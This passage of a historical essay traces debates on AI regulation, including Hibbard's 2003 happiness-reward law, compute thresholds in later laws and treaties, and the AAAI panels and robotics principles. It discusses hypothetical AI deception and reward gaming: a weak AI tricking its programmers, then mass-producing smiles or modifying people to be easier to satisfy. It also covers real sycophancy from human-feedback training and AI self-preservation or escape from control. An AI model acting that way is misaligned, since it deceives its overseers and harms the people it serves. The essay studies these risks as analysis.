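His reply on takeoff avoided the issue, and Goertzel raised it again on May 23. Goertzel thought the key disagreement was about how fast takeoff would be. In his view, regulation and careful peer review might help in a soft takeoff, while much of what the Institute said applied to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.

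Hibbard then accepted that regulation would come too late if machines improved faster than the public could react. But he expected progress to be slow, with the first intelligent machines perhaps decades away and the singularity years or decades after that. He argued that nobody had worked out how to connect words to experience, and that a machine couldn't reason intelligently about horses unless it knew how they look, sound, smell and feel. Even after a breakthrough, he thought, a superintelligence would need long experience to develop good judgment. Language models have since learned to discuss horses sensibly without being able to smell them, so his reasoning was at least partly wrong, but the public did get the years of visible progress that his political approach depended on.

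### Three policies and the objections to regulation

In the same message, dated May 26, Hibbard listed three options: prohibiting AI, as Joy wanted; leaving it unregulated, as the Institute and most SL4 members preferred; and allowing it under regulation. He considered prohibition technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth and freedom from work that AI could bring. He didn't think AI would stay unregulated either. Once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, he expected frightened voters to insist on regulation, as they would for nuclear power. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, but gave no calculation. Still, he thought an immediate law would be counterproductive, because nothing near real intelligence existed yet.

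List members had objected that officials would be too stupid to understand AI designs. Hibbard replied that the Manhattan Project's scientists had worked for the government, and that designers would have to prove to regulators that their systems were safe. He added that if some brilliant designers refused, others just as brilliant would cooperate.

A harder objection was that rules would slow down the honest projects and let an outlaw finish first. Hibbard answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network access, while honest projects would have the backing of corporations and governments. He could easily imagine a federal project with a budget on the scale of national defense, then about $400 billion a year. His reply holds only if AI needs large resources, but many on the list expected that a small group could succeed with a clever idea.

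Hibbard admitted that countries that refused to regulate were "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the democracies would cooperate and, because they were richer, reach a safe singularity first. Some people worried that AIs would outgrow their regulators' understanding, and he replied that safe AIs could design their successors and check one another's work. This approach depends heavily on the values of the first generation of AIs, which his draft law had to specify.

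### The draft

Yudkowsky responded the same day by challenging Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard replied on May 29 that he had no practical experience of politics, law or security, and that professionals would need to refine his ideas. His rule covered any artifact that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the only thing that rewards it at the start. A separate program would measure happiness. Experts in human behavior would train it, by supervised learning from examples, to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body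 language.

Hibbard guessed that N should be 10^15, based on the opinions of various experts. He wanted a number high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. Most weather models, which he knew from his own work, don't learn, so they would be exempt at any speed. Owners of "mundane" learning programs that needed more than N could apply for exemptions case by case, and inspectors would verify how they used the programs. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

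No computer in 2003 was that fast. Hibbard linked to a photograph of Japan's Earth Simulator as an example of the kind of place where machine intelligence would first appear. It performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of N. In 2001 Yudkowsky had put the speed of a single chip at about 10^9 operations per second, so reaching N would have taken a million chips.

Hibbard sketched two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could develop non-exempt learning machines above N. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with private contractors and perhaps several competing designs, and its huge resources would draw talented people away from outlaw projects. In the looser version, the government would also license outside projects. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied.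 The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews in both versions.

Hibbard proposed to find illegal projects by monitoring chips and recruiting informers. Chips are everywhere, but only a few factories make them. He had written an article against TCPA, an industry plan to put copyright protection into every chip, but now proposed something very similar for safety. Every chip above a speed of N/M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000, would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a tightly coupled problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and reserve them for inspected computing centers. An ambitious AI project would also need many experts, and the police could recruit informers among them, since people in outlaw groups take bribes, feud and turn each other in.

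International treaties would prohibit the military use of learning machines above N and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate inspection.

Hibbard listed several events that could ruin the plan. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine that does 10^30 operations per second. Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. Saddam Hussein might spend four truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire AI experts to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

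The PlayStation example, though a joke, shows a gap in the chip controls. A PlayStation 2 could perform about 6 × 10^9 operations per second, so a million of them would have a combined speed of six times N. But each console is far below N/M, even with M at 10,000, so none of its chips would contain the device that checks for a certificate. The police would have to notice that someone was buying consoles in bulk.

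The draft is a respectable answer to the first half of the challenge. Inspectors can count chips and estimate speeds, and designers can show which signal rewards their machine. Its effect on safety would have depended on the happiness rule.

### Where the happiness rule fails

Less than two hours later, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the design would kill everyone. He argued that people on a bliss drug would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The system would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace humans with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried. Yudkowsky added that democracy gives people an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress is dangerous because it can't tell how little it knows. He said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design.

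The flaw is more serious in a law than in one team's design, because every licensed project would be required to include it. An inspector at one of these projects would see a properly trained happiness detector and a machine that pleased everybody it met, and would approve the machine.

Hibbard replied the next morning that Yudkowsky was describing a simple reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that a baby starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into love for its mother as it learns. In the same way, an intelligent machine would come to connect human happiness with family, freedom, health and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

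But Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound. A machine could understand that people value freedom and still pursue whatever triggers its reward.

Hibbard's better argument, in the same message, was that Yudkowsky's attack would work against any value defined concretely enough for a machine to measure, and that the Institute's guidelines escaped it only by leaving their key words undefined. Regulators do face this dilemma. An inspector can check a precise value, but a powerful machine can find some way to satisfy it that nobody wanted. If the value is vague, the inspector has nothing to check.

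The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's original 2001 proposal in a draft book chapter and asked whether such an AI would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by drawings. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can't review its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, because the AI is the code. He argued that a young AI can't make molecular faces, so its trainers never teach it that they don't count, and by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it by frowning.

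Yudkowsky later illustrated this with a small example in *Magical Categories*. Suppose an AI's training examples are three smiles, labeled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled negative. The grown-up AI then encounters another smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. It could count the molecular faces as smiles or exclude them, since both classifications fit the training examples perfectly. Which it chooses depends on how it generalizes. The number of possible classifications is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles.

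Even a perfect definition of a human smile wouldn't help, he continued, because the AI could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and start making copies. One reader added that such an AI would have a strong motive to behave well while it was weak. It could earn far fewer smiles honestly than it could manufacture later, so its best plan would be to trick its programmers.

Hibbard had already changed the design on June 7, 2006, when he proposed that the machine keep learning from people what happiness is, instead of having its recognition of happiness fixed in advance. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, in which the machine recognizes humans as well as any human does, treats the dead as maximally unhappy so that it has no reason to kill unhappy people, and averages happiness so that it has no reason to change the number of people. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky addressed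 only the continued learning, replying that the machine would mass-produce whatever it classified as people agreeing that something was happiness.

Hibbard himself found another mistake, which he explained in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). The AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He credited other researchers with identifying the general problem and declared the smiley-face argument moot. He didn't mention the bliss drug from 2003, although drugging people is an obvious way to make them easier to satisfy.

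If Congress had passed Hibbard's draft in 2003, he would have wanted to repeal its central clause in 2012. This is fairly good evidence for Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that a law would lock in one theory of safety before anyone knew whether it was right.

Developers now use something like Hibbard's two steps. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, then reward a second model for producing such answers. This has led to flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it agreed with users and praised them too much. Flattery is far less extreme than mannequins, but the model still learned to please people in a way its makers hadn't intended.

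The quarrel ended with some goodwill. The paper in which Hibbard replaced his old design won the Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper at a 2012 conference, and he became a research associate there that December, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's chronology of his own work. He still put politics first, telling Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) that he worried less about an AI that fails to learn human values than about one that knows perfectly well what its rich and powerful masters want. Muehlhauser was just as worried about well-intentioned people who don't take unintended consequences seriously.

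### What N means today

A single chip can now run at roughly the speed that Hibbard thought would take a huge facility. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. On the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for weather and physics, it performs only about 7 × 10^13, less than a tenth of the draft's speed limit, N. The draft didn't specify the precision of an operation, so a court would have had to decide whether one H100 was a regulated machine.

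Hibbard's lower limit was no more than 10^12 operations per second. Only inspected centers could buy chips that exceeded it. He thought the limit would be plenty for people who needed their own computer for pictures and sound. High-end phones now contain processors that exceed it at low precision, so the sales ban, taken literally, would cover those phones.

Hibbard's draft limited computing speed, while current laws set thresholds for the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU applies its strictest rules on general-purpose models at 10^25 operations. A machine running at N, or 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.16 × 10^22 operations in a year and take about 317 years to reach that threshold. A developer would need more than 1,100 such machines to reach it in 100 days.

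A limit on a machine's speed is easier to check than a limit on its total computation. An inspector can work out the speed from the hardware before anyone switches it on, whereas checking the total means trusting the developer's records or watching the whole run. But a speed limit doesn't restrict how long a machine runs, so one just under N could legally learn for decades.

Both kinds of limit weaken as programmers find better methods, because the same amount of computing can then support more capable systems. Hibbard recognized this problem when he imagined Novamente succeeding with 10^11 operations per second. His definition of learning adds uncertainty because developers usually stop changing a model's internal settings before they release it. A company could argue that the finished model no longer learns and is therefore exempt, however capable it is.

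### Laws and licenses since then

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires a license or specifies what values a model should have.

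Hibbard also moved toward transparency. In 2005, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* still called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. By 2015, according to his chronology, he was campaigning for transparency in AI development, and he backed a petition for it the next year. Transparency requires less of a regulator, who doesn't need to know which values are right to make a company disclose the ones it chose.

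The United States has moved toward licensing without passing a licensing law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a nominally voluntary framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for oversight (Reddy, 2026, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). But within two weeks the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary licensing or preapproval regime.

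Hibbard would recognize the licenses but probably not the procedure, because he wanted a written rule, public trials, review by the National Academies and the consent of voters. According to a 2026 article by the Center for American Progress, the administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, so the public can't read the standard. The legal basis is also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats the export rules as a strained fit and notes that in May 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the export control list.

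A test of abilities avoids the problem of better algorithms, because a dangerous model fails the test no matter how little computing was used to build it. However, the model must exist before anyone can test it.

His chip controls also have a partial successor in the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would require advanced chips for export to include a way of verifying their location, which would help catch smugglers. Hibbard's chips would also have checked what they were computing and shut themselves down, a far more intrusive control that is much harder to make tamper-proof.

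### The Institute's successor proposes a treaty

The modern proposal most similar to Hibbard's enforcement plan comes from MIRI, the renamed Institute, which had rejected his plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. All four lead authors work at MIRI.

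Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The lower limit for a ban is below the scale of some models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24. For comparison, here is how long a single machine at Hibbard's N would need to reach each of these totals:

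| Total operations in training | Rule above that total | Time at 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 116 days |
| 10^24 | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 32 years |
| 10^25 | Strictest EU duties for general-purpose models | 317 years |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 3,170 years |

Member countries would track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies, power consumption records and whistleblowers to find existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 10^15 operations per second each, sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of computation but only about a week to reach the monitoring threshold, so some runs that need approval could still go undetected. Inspectors would at first have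 physical access to the chips. Members would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which could reduce the need for inspections.

This reverses the Institute's position in 2001, when Yudkowsky called a worldwide halt "implausible to the point of impossibility". It also goes beyond Hibbard, who wanted to regulate AI and thought prohibition couldn't work. Muehlhauser had already suggested in 2012 treating machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared that this might set off an arms race. Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Scher and colleagues start from its argument that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

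In 2003 Yudkowsky denied that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe, and Scher and colleagues still hold that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Training now sets billions or trillions of numbers that no one can read like ordinary code, so inspectors can learn even less from a design than he expected. Their proposed treaty avoids this problem by having inspectors count chips and operations instead of judging whether an AI is friendly. Hibbard's speed limit could have worked the same way if he had attached a ban to it and left happiness out.

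Limits based on counting computation weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. If that went on for ten years, work that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^19, which a single machine at N could finish in under five hours. They therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, much as Hibbard wanted the police to cultivate informers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

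The treaty would also leave most existing chips in use, so people could keep running the models they have. A country that broke the agreement might then be able to train a dangerous model before the others could stop it. If the chips and the factories were destroyed, training one would take perhaps a decade, but Scher and colleagues judged the milder version more likely to win support.

Hibbard hoped that democracies would reach a safe singularity before anyone else could build an unsafe one. The MIRI proposal needs China's agreement from the start, because a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding the limits as political support grows.

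## Mainstream researchers take up the question: the AAAI panel of 2009 and the UK robotics principles of 2010

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society whose members included many of the field's leading researchers, began its own study of AI's long-term effects. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

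The brief, which is still on AAAI's website, covered much of what worried the friendly AI writers. It cited the statistician I. J. Good on an "intelligence explosion" and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge on the "singularity". The panel was to respond to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider the value of guidelines for research and of policies that would constrain how autonomous systems behave.

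The panel had 25 members, including its two chairs. Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden were among them. The members worked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar, a conference center in Pacific Grove, California. David McAllester led a group on the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, Milind Tambe one on nearer-term disruption, and David Waltz one on ethics and law. AAAI's list also has the word "Guidelines" in the title of McAllester's group. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report published that August, omits the word and proposes no guidelines for research.

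### Skepticism and reassurance

The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a singularity, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's group thought the public, science fiction writers and futurists focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. It suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

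The interim report contains very little of that explanation. The closest it comes is a remark, in a passage about something else, that AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that researchers themselves found the pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a good reason to think that human-level AI is not near, but a much weaker reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion, which on Good's account starts only when machines can design better machines. Until then, even someone who expects an explosion could expect slow progress.

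The same group wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, because this work would show how likely each form was. These requests were sensible, but they fit poorly with the outreach plan. If nobody had yet properly defined an intelligence explosion or studied its likelihood, it was early to tell the public that one was unlikely.

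The other two groups stayed closer to existing technology. Tambe's group wanted research on protecting privacy, on passing control between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns about a person over a long period and then acts in secret. The panel knew of no such case but recommended starting work on defenses before one appeared. Waltz's group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does costly, unforeseen damage, and what happens to people who interact with machines that appear to care about them.

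Newspapers did not pick up the reassurance. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage that includes a New York Times article of July 25, 2009, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Why the 1975 Asilomar meeting was a poor model

Asilomar is famous among scientists for a 1975 meeting at which molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, genetic material that they had recently learned to modify. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they picked the site mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they also had the symbolism in mind. They admired the biologists' sense of responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the 1975 one.

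They thought the similarity ended there. The biologists had suddenly gained a new ability, needed to decide quickly what to do about it, and met during a moratorium on the research. AI had no sudden breakthrough and no moratorium. Some panelists thought any urgency came from non-experts who had been reading about the singularity.

About five years later, Selman gave a different reason in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk. He pointed out that the biologists' experiments carried an immediate risk to the researchers and to the population. Physical containment and a ban on certain experiments dealt with a significant part of that risk. He thought AI researchers might be able to agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the technologies in those drones have other uses. Face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars and trading systems need autonomy.

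The 2009 reason stopped applying as soon as progress sped up. Selman's later reason does not depend on speed, but it assumes there is nothing physical to contain. That was reasonable when a good AI experiment could run on ordinary computers, but it is less reasonable for the largest models, which need many thousands of specialized chips. The treaty that MIRI now proposes is based on counting those chips.

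Selman preferred to build the safeguards into the machines. He suggested provable limits on what a system can do, or separate AI modules that monitor a running system, and he called the approach "Friendly AI by design", crediting the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He recognized that the main difficulty with proofs about a system's behavior is that they have to cover environments nobody has described yet. He and Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for rather different plans, because Yudkowsky had rejected outside restraints like the monitoring modules in 2001.

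### LessWrong's complaint, and a change of opinion

Members of LessWrong did not notice the interim report until 2010, when one of them found it through a discussion on Hacker News. The member quoted the passages on skepticism and outreach, wondered how the forum had missed them, and complained of finding nothing the panel had published to justify its position.

That was a fair complaint, since the panel had recommended sharing its reasons. Horvitz and Selman had described their report as provisional, with a final one to follow, but AAAI's page on the panel still links only to that report and some briefing slides. Experts can hold an opinion without writing out a proof, though, and the people predicting an intelligence explosion had not proved anything either.

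Selman's slides give some idea of the reasons. He recalled that in 2009 people generally felt the subject deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main cause, he wrote, was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed techniques for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that another component would supply information about the system's surroundings, but until then none could. He noted that Thrun's self-driving car Stanley had driven "blind" in 2005. Once systems could see and hear, all those older techniques became usable in the real world.

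He also listed other causes: far more computing power and data, human knowledge crowdsourced online, and commercial investment from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale unprecedented in the field. Neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, turned out to need several orders of magnitude more data and computation than anyone had given them. Selman admitted that nobody had predicted this and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks.

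None of these is a new argument about an AI's goals or about self-improvement. Researchers became more worried because their machines got better, which suggests that their earlier calm had rested largely on the machines being bad. And the field's experts had failed to foresee the most important development of the next five years in their own subject, so their confidence about the distant future should not have counted for much. (The Singularity Institute had not foreseen it either.)

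Horvitz changed his position less. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a program that would report on AI's effects every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the idea to the AAAI panel. He listed loss of control as an open question, asking whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what people could do in advance. He wrote that research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or might show how to make them less likely. He also asked whether a system could recognize that it did not know enough to act and turn to a person for help, as the fourth AI does in Yudkowsky's story about loving mommy and daddy. But he still expected the harm from delays in using good technology to outweigh the concerns some people had raised, and he worried that premature anxiety could slow or stop valuable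 research.

### Rules for roboticists instead of robots

British researchers, unlike the AAAI panel, wrote some rules. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) brought about 25 people to a hotel in the New Forest to discuss the ethics of robotics. They included roboticists, lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and at least one art historian. In a blog post from the meeting, *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2010) said he had always insisted that Asimov's Laws of Robotics had no value outside fiction.

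The group published its draft online in 2011. Winfield (2011) described the result as "not laws for robots, but guiding principles for roboticists". Fourteen of the participants later put it into a journal unchanged, as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*. Margaret Boden, the first author, had also sat on the AAAI panel. Each of the five rules came with a commentary:

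| Rule, in brief | From the commentary |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. | Robots have many uses, as knives do, and a determined user could turn almost any of them into a weapon. The rule covers what the robot is for. |
| 2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law, as far as practicable. | A care robot may usefully send a patient's data to a hospital around the clock, but the patient has a right to privacy and can refuse treatment. |
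| 3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security. | Toys and household appliances already have safety standards and tests. Robots need them before they go on sale. |
| 4. Robots are manufactured artifacts. Makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. | An owner who loves a robot pet might pay for "needs" that its manufacturer invented. |
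| 5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. | Britain registers the keepers of cars but not of dogs. Robots should be treated like cars. |

The group gave several reasons for addressing people. A robot can't know every way in which a human might come to harm, and it can't obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. Asimov's own stories are about the loopholes in his laws. The group's main reason, though, was that only people can be the subjects of a law. If a robot breaks the law, one or more people are always responsible.

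Boden and colleagues rejected Asimov's Laws because they saw no will to build or constrain in robots, which they called "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools". Yudkowsky had rejected the laws for nearly the opposite reason: he wanted programmers to build a good will into the machine.

This rule works well for assigning blame, even when machines learn. A court can hold a company liable for damage it didn't foresee, and manufacturers can't blame the robot. But the rule protects people only from harms small enough to compensate. A register of owners helps an injured person find someone to claim against. It doesn't help if the damage is too great for anybody to pay for, or if nobody survives to claim, and those were the cases that concerned the Singularity Institute. In such cases, safety would depend entirely on rule 3, and so on whether anyone knows how to test an advanced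 machine before its release. Boden and colleagues could cite kite-marks and methods for finding software bugs, which are adequate for products such as robot vacuum cleaners.

Silicon Valley Robotics borrowed the five rules for its Good Robot Design Council but, in the version that Robohub published, removed the national security exception from rule 1, the weapons rule. The group also added that robots should not misrepresent their capabilities. The British drafters went further than existing law in one place, by deleting a phrase that would have let owners give a robot "self-defense" capabilities, such as a built-in taser to deter thieves.

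In April 2016 a British AI society, the AISB, held a workshop in Sheffield to debate the principles. A University of Oxford account argued that in such a fast-moving field, keeping a code of ethics open to discussion matters at least as much as getting it right. The drafters had made a similar point in 2011, when they called the rules a living document rather than hard-and-fast laws. Treating the rules as a way to stimulate debate answers most criticisms of their wording, but it also means that nobody can break them.

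Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, presented a paper on what the principles meant at the workshop and published a revised version the next year. In a note added by 2023 to the online text of *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), she told a student that the best five principles were now the G20/OECD principles of 2019, which China and 49 other countries had signed up to. The British principles never had that kind of backing, although BS 8611, a British Standards guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporated them in 2016.

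The group also drew up seven messages that served as research norms for its own profession. One warns that bad practice hurts everybody, because a few irresponsible researchers could leave roboticists in the position of scientists working on genetically modified crops, whom nobody believed when they spoke to the press. Another commits roboticists to contacting journalists who publish erroneous stories. The AAAI panel shared this worry about public fear. In the sixth message the drafters asked whether there should be limits on openness, and in the commentary they wondered what happens when "script kiddies", amateurs running other people's hacking tools, get hold of robots. They were all strongly in favor of open-source software and thought they needed help with the question. The Singularity Institute's wariness about publishing was one answer to it.

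### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, took AI researchers back to Asilomar. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research center whose founders took part, described the conference as a sequel to the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. This time the participants produced guidelines, which the Future of Life Institute published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). There are 23 principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues.

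Principle 19 is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus on them. The 2009 panel had wanted to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. Eight years later, participants in a meeting at the same place treated those outcomes as something to plan for. Under principle 22, any system designed to improve or copy itself recursively should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Under principle 5, developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety.

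Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 endorsements early on, including 880 from robotics and AI researchers, and the total has since reached 5,720. But signing was easy, and the principles don't specify what counts as a strict measure or who would check it. Hibbard's earlier complaint about the words "valid" and "good" also applies to "strict". A company could sign principle 5 and still race, and other signatories would have no agreed way to show that it had.

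The Future of Life Institute later asked for much more. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

Nineteen past, present and incoming AAAI presidents, including seven members of the 2009 panel, signed a letter on AAAI's website after Francesca Rossi of IBM became president in 2022. They wanted more work on safety, better risk assessment, and openness from companies about their efforts, and they asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications". They did not mention a pause or the loss of human control.

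### AAAI returns to the subject in 2025

Rossi then commissioned a second presidential panel. She recruited 24 researchers, seven of whom, including Horvitz and Selman, had served on the first. AAAI (2025) published their report in March of that year. It has chapters on 17 topics and includes the results of a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them based in academia.

In their chapter on ethics and safety, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell explain why the field had been so reluctant to discuss the long term. AI had gone through several "winters", when funding and respect dried up after researchers promised too much. Those who stayed learned not to speculate about the future, and outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did it instead. If this explanation is right, the skepticism of 2009 came partly from an understandable professional caution, which has no bearing on whether the new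 predictions were true.

Conitzer and Russell also sympathetically presented an argument that the first panel had passed over. It is hard to specify an objective correctly, so a highly capable machine will probably end up with the wrong one. Almost any objective gives a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, so people may be unable to stop it. They listed research questions that the friendly AI writers would have recognized, including what the early signs of an AI escaping human control would be, and whether anyone can formally verify that a system meets a safety requirement or whether this is hopeless with neural networks. Verification was the only long-term research that the 2009 panel clearly supported, and whether it was possible was still unresolved sixteen years later.

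Conitzer and Russell noted that only five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behavior with an English sentence, such as an instruction to answer as a peaceful and wise person like Gandhi might. Developers now do this, though the two consider current alignment methods extremely brittle.

The 2009 panel's nearer-term warnings have held up better than its reassurance. The 2025 chapter describes romance scams in which AI changes the scammer's face during a live video call, similar to the criminal uses that Tambe's group wanted to prepare for. It also cites a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. Waltz's group had worried about machines that seem to care, and the fourth British rule was meant to protect vulnerable users from such machines.

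Survey respondents who answered the safety questions chose misinformation (75 percent) and privacy (59 percent) as the most pressing ethical challenges. To address them, 72 percent favored technical research and 61 percent favored regulation. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Most of these percentages are exact fractions of 160, so they probably come from about a third of the sample, presumably the third that cares most about safety.

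The result that attracted the most attention was on AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with forecasts from the heads of leading companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said AGI could come as early as 2026. But the question covered only the methods of early 2025, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon through some improvement. Both the methods and the systems have advanced a long way since. On LessWrong, van der Weij shared the figure and remarked that he hadn't seen the report posted anywhere, much as another member had said about its predecessor in 2010.

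A far larger survey suggests that most researchers still put other dangers first. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyzed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. The answers don't quite support that conclusion, because someone who thinks human extinction has a 5 percent chance and a flood of misinformation is certain might well name misinformation as their main worry.

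Seventy-seven percent of the AAAI respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Seventy percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, but 82 percent thought AGI systems developed by private companies should be under public control. Hibbard had taken roughly that position in 2003, when most of the SL4 list disagreed with him.

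## Ben Goertzel's 2010 case against requiring proof of safety first

The AAAI panel proposed no guidelines for research, but many people around the Singularity Institute held AI developers to the very strict rule that nobody should build an AGI without first showing that its design is safe. The only penalty for ignoring this rule was disapproval.

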